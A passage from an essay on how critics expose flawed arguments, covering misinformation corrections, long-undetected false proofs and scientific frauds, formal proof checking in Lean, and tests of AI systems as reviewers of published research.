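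The third possibility is that readers are behaving sensibly because they don't fully believe the correction. Suppose a reader still gives a 10% chance that the closet held paint and gas. Oily smoke and explosions might be five times as likely in a fire with paint and gas as in one with only paper and envelopes. The odds then rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%. This reader would say that the closet was probably empty, but could still reasonably mention paint when asked about the fumes. If gasoline-soaked rags explain the smoke and explosions equally well, the probability falls back to 10%. The success of replacement explanations therefore doesn't favour the idea that readers keep an unrevised mental model over the idea that they are reasoning sensibly.

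Reminders are more useful for telling these two apart. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study from 2026, the false claim influenced readers less when the text explicitly reminded them of it. A reminder adds no new evidence about the event, so someone who had already weighed all the evidence would have no reason to respond to it. But it could help people notice the contradiction and revise their understanding of what happened.

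Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the mental-model explanation directly with 435 people. Participants read that a pharmaceutical company had killed fish by dumping chemicals in a river, and later that no evidence supported this. The person making each statement was either a journalist with an accurate record or a blogger who had spread false information. Half the participants learned this before they read the statement, and the rest learned it only after they had read it and answered nine questions about how they understood the events. After 45 minutes of other tasks, everyone rated statements, including one about whether the company should take responsibility.

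When participants knew the sources in advance, a credible accuser raised agreement with the accusation by about 0.7 standard deviations, and a credible corrector lowered it by about 0.6. When they learned about the sources afterwards, neither source's credibility had a detectable effect. In both groups, participants' understanding of events just after the correction predicted their later answers.

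These results count against an explanation based only on retrieval, because everyone had the information about the sources long before the final questions. They count equally against the idea that readers are simply rational, because a rational reader who learns that the accuser is unreliable should trust the accusation less, however late they learn it. But participants may have forgotten the late information. Hey and colleagues didn't test whether they remembered it, since they showed the descriptions again when they asked people to rate the sources. The corrector's credibility also had some effect that people's revised understanding didn't explain.

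All three processes probably occur. People seem to give more weight to sources they trust, but mainly while they are taking a statement in, and afterwards they reason from the picture they have formed. If so, it would be risky for a critic to attack only the arguer's reliability after the judge has absorbed the argument, and a deceiver would have a reason to discredit critics before they speak.

### Do corrections usually backfire?

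Ecker and colleagues review three versions of the common idea that correcting people tends to strengthen their false beliefs, and find little support for any of them. A correction backfires only if people end up believing the claim more than they would have without it. In continued influence, by contrast, the correction works but the claim still influences people somewhat.

The most widely discussed claim about corrections backfiring is that people hold a belief more strongly when a correction threatens their worldview. Other researchers have had difficulty replicating the early demonstrations, partly because the original measures were unreliable. Studies still occasionally report the effect, but even unwelcome corrections typically reduce belief in the false claim somewhat.

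A second worry is that repeating a myth to refute it makes it more familiar and so more believable. In one much-discussed finding, leaflets listing "myths versus facts" could backfire within half an hour. Such findings have failed to replicate or remain unpublished, and the benefit of reminders is evidence against this worry. Ecker and colleagues recommend stating the false claim once, after a warning that it is false.

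The remaining worry is that too many counterarguments overwhelm people. In the only study to test this, more counterarguments worked better, provided they were relevant. This worry therefore gives a critic little reason to hold back relevant objections.

### Retracted papers

Retracting a scientific paper doesn't always stop people from using its claims. Researchers continue to cite papers after journals have retracted them, including Andrew Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism. Ecker and colleagues suggest that the continued influence effect may help explain why belief in such a link persists.

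Citation counts alone, however, are weak evidence of the effect. Some authors cite Wakefield's paper as an example of discredited research. Others cite a retracted paper because they saved a copy years ago and never saw the retraction notice. The laboratory effect corresponds only to authors who know about the retraction and still rely on the finding. Counting them would require reading the citing papers and checking how each author uses the retracted work.

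A count would also miss indirect influence. Suppose a review averages ten trials of a drug, and a journal later retracts the most favourable one. Doctors who follow the review still act on an inflated average, even if none of them has heard of the retracted trial. The reviewers would have to recalculate the average, just as a reader of the warehouse story has to rethink the explosions.

### Testing inferences as well as verdicts

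The main consequence for the critic test is that a reversed verdict can overstate what the critic achieved. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, for example, corrections pushed belief below its starting level, but people were rating the theory itself, not what they would later infer from it.

Testers can fix this by adding the kind of inference questions that psychologists already use, and asking them after a delay. For example, a judge might correctly say that the job applicant never won the prize, which belonged to someone with the same name. Testers could then ask how well the applicant would handle an independent project, or what salary would be fair. The false claim about the prize could still influence the answers, even though the questions don't mention it.

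The test would need three groups of judges. One hears the argument, another hears the argument and the critic, and a third hears neither. If A, C and N are their average scores on the inference questions, then

share of the influence that remains = (C − N) / (A − N).

In Johnson and Seifert's first 1993 experiment, students averaged 3.88 inferences about paint and gas without a correction and 3.40 with one. With the group that read about the shop as the baseline, about 83% of the influence remained after the denial. The same calculation gives about 23% for the denial with evidence of arson. Each group had only about 20 students, so these figures are rough, but they show that a verdict on a claim can leave out large differences in how much the claim still influences people.

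Johnson and Seifert waited ten minutes before asking their questions, and Hey and colleagues waited 45 minutes. Ecker and colleagues report that the benefits of a correction can last several weeks but sometimes fade sooner. Testers should therefore ask again after a week or more, with different questions so judges can't repeat their earlier answers.

They should also run the same test on sound arguments that a critic has wrongly refuted. In those cases, the remaining influence is welcome because the judge is still reasoning partly from the truth. The inference score should therefore be reported alongside the verdict as a measure of how much of the argument's influence survives, and should not be used by itself to decide whether the argument was misleading.

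## What do errors that fooled experts for years show?

When people can't check an argument themselves, they often ask whether experts accept it. Experts have sometimes accepted false proofs for decades, although anyone with a good library could have read them. They have also accepted fabricated evidence. Such cases show what kept critics from finding the errors sooner. They can't show how often experts are wrong, because we only hear about the errors that somebody eventually found.

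### Three false proofs

In 1879, the English lawyer and mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe set that region aside, coloured the rest, and put it back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. If they use all four, some of them need recolouring.

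Kempe recoloured whole chains of regions. He started at a red neighbour and followed every connected region that was red or yellow. Swapping the two colours along this chain keeps the colouring valid and turns the neighbour yellow. This removes a red neighbour unless the chain also contains a yellow neighbour, which would become red.

In the hardest case, a region has five neighbours, coloured, say, blue, red, green, yellow and red in order. To free red for that region, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, red with yellow starting from one red neighbour and red with green starting from the other. Either swap works alone, but doing both can fail, because one may turn a yellow region red while the other turns the green region next to it red.

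In 1890, 11 years after Kempe's paper, Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's four-colour argument fails. Charles de la Vallée Poussin showed the same thing in 1896 with an example of only 15 regions. Heawood also found that Kempe's method proves a weaker theorem, that five colours are enough.

Kempe's conclusion was still true, and mathematicians proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Heawood's map shows only that Kempe's method fails. After hearing Heawood, a judge should therefore move from "yes" to "no" if asked whether Kempe proved the theorem, but only from "yes" to "undecided" if asked whether four colours are enough. Anyone who applies the critic test to a proof should ask whether the argument proves its conclusion, rather than whether the conclusion is true.

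Henri Dulac's error lasted much longer. In 1923, he published a proof that a flow in the plane has only finitely many limit cycles if polynomials determine its direction at every point. A limit cycle is a closed loop in the flow with no other closed loops right beside it.

To look for closed loops, draw a short line across the flow and release a cork at distance x from one end. Let f(x) be the place where the cork next crosses the line. The cork has followed a closed loop if f(x) − x = 0. In the difficult cases Dulac approximated this difference with a series, and he treated a series whose terms are all zero as if the difference itself were zero. A counterexample to that step is

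f(x) − x = e^(−1/x) · sin(1/x).

As x approaches 0 from above, e^(−1/x) sin(1/x) shrinks faster than any power of x, so every term of its series is zero. At x = 0.01, the factor e^(−1/x) is already about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But the function still oscillates, crossing zero at 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on, and each crossing would be a separate limit cycle. Dulac had not ruled out a flow that behaves like this.

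Yulij Ilyashenko discovered the gap in 1981 while lecturing on the problem, according to *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* (2018), which follows his own history of the subject. *Hilbert's 16th problem. When variational principles meet differential systems* (2014) dates the discovery to 1985, when he published an article on Dulac's work. By the 1981 date, the gap went unnoticed for about 58 years.

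Ilyashenko and Jean Écalle separately published much longer proofs in 1991 and 1992, which seemed to show that Dulac had been right in principle. Then *On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"* (2024) presented evidence of a gap in Ilyashenko's proof, more than 30 years after it appeared. (The objection doesn't concern Écalle's.)

In 1991, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published their proof about describing shapes with algebra. The algebra lists a shape's points, the paths between points, the ways of sliding one path into another, and so on. The rules for combining these can be strict or loose. Under a strict rule, following a path and then standing still is exactly the same as following the path, while under a loose rule you only need to be able to slide one into the other. They claimed that strict rules are enough to describe every shape, if we ignore stretching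 and bending.

In 1998, Carlos Simpson showed in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* that strict 3-groupoids cannot fully describe even an ordinary sphere. Roughly, moving two patches of surface around each other on a sphere can leave a twist that strict rules cannot represent.

*Weak identity arrows in higher categories* recounts that Simpson couldn't find the mistake in the earlier proof, so he concluded that one of the two papers had to contain an error. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, remained confident until he confirmed the error in the autumn of 2013, according to Nautilus.

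Even then, nobody had shown exactly where the proof went wrong. *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) reports that this was still unclear, although mathematicians had largely sided with Simpson. *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) traced the mistake to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4. According to that sentence, a series of elementary steps, such as moving brackets or inserting trivial pieces, always leads from one arrangement to another. The 2020 paper gives a counterexample. *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025) also credits work by Henry from 2019.

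In 1998, the two papers contradicted each other, like the arguments about Nixon in Dung's framework, and a cautious judge would have accepted neither. Mathematicians eventually decided between them without finding the flaw, just as Barnes trusted the argument about perpetual motion over one whose mistake she couldn't find. A critic can therefore sometimes win by proving the opposite. But someone who trusts the original proof can reply that the mistake must be in the critic's paper, as Voevodsky believed for 15 years.

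### Evidence that critics could not examine

All three false proofs contained everything a critic needed to find the error. When evidence is forged or altered, however, the published account leaves out whatever would expose it.

In December 1912, the amateur collector Charles Dawson and Arthur Smith Woodward, a geologist at the British Museum, presented pieces of a skull and jaw from a gravel pit at Piltdown in southern England. The skull looked human and the jaw looked like an ape's, which fitted the idea that our ancestors developed large brains first. Within a year the anatomist David Waterston objected that the jaw belonged to an ape. His objection became less convincing in 1917, when Woodward announced similar remains that Dawson had reported from a second site, because a second accidental mixture of a human skull and an ape's jaw was not believable. But the second find came from the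 same collector, so nobody had reason to treat it as independent.

Most researchers studied plaster casts of the Piltdown bones, which preserved their shape but not their chemistry. Buried bones absorb fluorine from groundwater, so bones that have been in the same gravel for the same time should contain similar amounts. By 1949, Kenneth Oakley had shown that the Piltdown bones contained too little fluorine to be as old as people thought. In 1953, Oakley, Joseph Weiner and Wilfrid Le Gros Clark used a more sensitive test and found that the jaw was modern. Somebody had filed down its teeth and stained the bones to look ancient.

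By then anthropologists also had reason to suspect the Piltdown skull. Fossils from Africa had small brains and rather human-like teeth, the opposite of Piltdown, so the skull no longer fitted any plausible account of human evolution.

The fabrications of Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, lasted only a few years. He reported, among other things, transistors made from a single layer of molecules. Researchers at other laboratories failed to reproduce his results, but they couldn't tell whether the results were false or they themselves lacked his skill at preparing samples. In 2002, the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen drew attention to graphs from supposedly different experiments that contained identical random noise. If the noise at each point could take one of ten equally likely levels, two independent graphs with 20 points each would match by chance once in 10²⁰ comparisons.

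Bell Labs appointed a committee of outside scientists, who found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations they examined. When the committee asked for the original data, it learned that Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of the files.

The 2006 Alzheimer's paper by Sylvain Lesné and colleagues is less clear-cut. The researchers reported that injecting rats with a particular protein clump from mouse brains impaired the rats' memory. Their evidence included western blots, images whose dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains. In 2022, the journal *Science* published an investigation based largely on work by the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag, who had found signs that someone had altered the blots. Schrag said he couldn't prove misconduct without the original images.

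*Nature* retracted the paper in 2024, citing signs of splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool. Karen Ashe, the senior researcher, accepted that the images had been manipulated but maintained that the conclusions were sound. Lesné disagreed with the retraction.

### What made exposure possible?

| Case | Years until exposure | Did critics have the same evidence? | Did anyone have a motive to look? | What exposed it |
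|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe | 11 | Yes | Little, once the problem seemed solved | A map on which the recolouring fails |
| Dulac | 58 | Yes | Little, until Ilyashenko took up the problem | A gap in the step from series to function |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky | 7 to the counterexample, about 28 to locating the flaw | Yes | Yes, because the result threatened a rival approach | The case of the sphere |
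| Piltdown | 41 | Usually only casts | Increasingly, as other fossils contradicted it | A fluorine test on the original bones |
| Schön | At most about 4 | Graphs, but not raw data | Yes, because other laboratories couldn't reproduce the results | Identical noise in different graphs |
| Lesné | 16, and 18 to retraction | Published images, but not originals | Yes, among researchers scrutinising Alzheimer's studies | Close examination of the images |

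The proofs show that equal access to the evidence isn't enough by itself to expose an error. For more than half a century, anyone who could follow Dulac's mathematics had the same evidence as Ilyashenko, but they may have lacked a reason to check it. A technical argument by a trusted author can get very few careful readers, particularly if it resembles arguments that everyone knows to be correct. Those who accept the theorem also gain nothing from going through the proof again.

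Motive probably explains part of why critics took longer to find Dulac's gap than the one in a bolder claim in the same field. Petrovskii and Landis published a claimed full solution of this part of Hilbert's sixteenth problem in 1955–57, including a formula limiting the number of cycles, and somebody found a gap by 1959. Kapranov and Voevodsky's result also mattered to other people's work, since it would have made loose rules largely unnecessary. Six cases can't establish a pattern, though, and motives can be accidental, as Schrag's was. He came across Lesné's images while examining research behind a different Alzheimer's drug for a lawyer, who had paid him on behalf of clients who would profit if the drug maker's shares fell.

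In the fraud cases, critics could pursue a suspicion only as far as their access to the evidence allowed. Waterston was right about the jaw, but he could not have shown from its shape that somebody had stained it. The published graphs and blots contained clues that let outsiders start an investigation, but they needed the raw data to finish it. An equal opponent with access to Schön's files would have discovered almost at once that he had hardly any raw data.

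### A judge that nobody can persuade

Mathematicians no longer have to rely on readers to notice a bad step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A mathematician writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel accepts a step only if the rules permit it. To formalise his argument, Kempe would have had to prove that his two swaps never leave neighbouring regions the same colour, which he couldn't have done. Hales lists the four-colour theorem among those that now have formal proofs.

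The kernel replaces the judge in the critic test, so a famous name, a confident tone and the order of the speakers don't affect the verdict. Even an obfuscated argument would fail, because the kernel checks every step.

The most striking example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It comprises about 17 million lines of Lean, so a person reading one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months. The next day, volunteers certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed four things:

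1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid according to several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages.

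*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on university computers that covered all 175,187 files and found no errors. The theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Rubinstein's human-readable guide is a working draft, and the 265-page version of 22 November derives the hypothesis from thirteen others that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore knew the proof was correct before anyone had written out a full explanation of why it works.

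Machine checking adds less when specialists have already examined a proof thoroughly. After Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard put the chance that Andrew Wiles's original proof is correct at 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He thought most number theorists were already at 100%.

### What the machine doesn't check

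The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but specialists still have to confirm, as Kallel and El Louadi noted, that it is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example in which somebody tries to write Fermat's Last Theorem as follows:

*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

This looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, so nobody could prove it and the mistake would be discovered. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents divisible by 4, the proof would succeed, because Fermat himself proved those cases.

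Such mismatches occur in practice, though they aren't always mistakes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily think so. One of these papers claims to settle an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper.

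The statement can also be long. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones. A critic is still much better off, because they no longer have to search the proof itself.

The checking software may have faults of its own. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked. The certification of the Riemann hypothesis guards against such bugs by using several checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. An author could also slip in an extra axiom. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announces a public registry meant to help people who aren't Lean experts find out what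 a piece of code really proves.

No proof checker could have exposed the Piltdown hoax, because a program can verify that a conclusion follows from a measurement but not that anyone made the measurement.

### AI systems as critics of published research

Few published papers contain formal proofs, but AI systems can also look for errors in ordinary ones.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. A second pass removed doubtful findings. The researchers then examined 316 reported mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. To estimate how much the system missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them.

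Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They tested twelve AI reviewers, including one of their own, Skepthical, and counted false alarms on the unaltered papers. A panel of AI models did most of the scoring.

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on 29 real errors that had led to corrections or retractions in mathematics and computer science. The tool, which splits a paper into sections and examines each in depth, found 26 of the errors, while a single request to the same underlying model found 16.

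| Test | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 60% | 17% of reported errors |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, best reviewer on astrophysics | 71% | 3% of reported errors |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, best reviewer on machine learning | 81% | 13% of reported errors |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 90% | In surveys from two conferences, 56% and 65% of authors called the feedback mostly or entirely factual |

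These false-alarm rates are shares of all objections, which can differ a lot from the share of sound papers that faced a false objection. The best reviewer on astrophysics raised 106 objections to 15 unaltered papers, and about three were false, so up to 20% of the papers faced at least one false objection. On machine learning, the best reviewer raised nine false objections, which could have affected up to 60% of the papers. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Of the leading systems' objections of this kind, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

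It also makes little sense to ask an AI reviewer only whether a paper contains an error. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), one small model reported "clear errors" in almost every article. The system used by Bianchi and colleagues reported at least one mistake in 99% of papers, and most of the mistakes the researchers checked were real but minor. Heawood's objection mattered because Kempe's proof depended on the faulty step. The system was less dependable at judging whether a mistake mattered in this way. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it marked 76 as potentially serious and the researchers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62.

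Access to evidence also made a difference for AI critics. Some of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted misreported another paper's findings. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did, much as Dulac's readers had access to evidence they didn't use.

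Missing information is harder to plant and probably harder to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test built from 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found nearly all the errors in the first set, and making them subtler required deleting text as well as changing it. The test doesn't measure false alarms.

Sometimes the AI system has turned out to be right and the experts' answer key wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems. They initially marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. The experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, all those answers proved correct. The researchers don't say how many answers this affected, but the final score was 49 out of 50. An experiment that uses expert answers to identify a critic's false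 alarms may therefore count some valid objections as false alarms.

A counterexample is especially valuable because people can check it quickly. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician describes missing a false claim while reading an AI-written account of some algebra. Another AI system found the claim and supplied a counterexample. Heawood made the same kind of criticism. A judge who is given a counterexample has to take much less on trust than one who is told only that a step looks doubtful.

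None of these tests shows whether AI critics would have caught the errors that lasted longest. Testing them on Kempe's proof wouldn't show this either, because their training data probably covers Heawood's map. The 29 errors in Google's test were also public beforehand, so the model's training data may have included some of them. *From Euler to Today* (2025) reports that an AI search found errors in works by Euler and Dirichlet, but the study's own author validated the findings. A better test would have AI systems examine proofs that mathematicians still accept and state each objection in a form that a computer or an independent specialist can check.

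### How much does surviving scrutiny prove?

Suppose 10% of arguments in some field have a serious flaw, and sound arguments always survive scrutiny. If a flawed argument survives with probability s, the chance that a surviving argument is flawed is

0.1s / (0.1s + 0.9).

The value of s depends on who looked and what they could see, as three invented cases show.

| Who looked | Chance that a flaw survives | Chance that a surviving argument is flawed |
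|---|---|---|
| Two specialists check every line, each with a 60% chance of finding the flaw | 16% | 2% |
| Fifty people use the result, each with a 1% chance of noticing the flaw | 61% | 6% |
| A thousand people read the paper without the data that would reveal the flaw | 100% | 10% |

The thousand readers add nothing, because none of them could have found the flaw. The first row is based on the assumption that the two specialists' mistakes are independent. If both would overlook the same step, s rises to 40% and the final figure to about 4%.

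Time helps expose an error only if it brings more people who actually check the argument, better access to the evidence, or new tools. Decades of studying casts of the Piltdown jaw did little to test whether it was genuine, and chemical tests on the bones themselves later settled the question. Forty years without a refutation is therefore incomplete evidence that an argument is sound. We also need to know how many people checked the crucial steps, whether they had the original data, and what they would have gained from finding a mistake.

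Journals could record much of this. A referee might state which proofs they checked line by line and which data files they opened, and an AI reviewer's report could include how often it catches planted errors of the same kind. People could then estimate s for a particular paper instead of guessing it from the paper's age or the authors' reputation.
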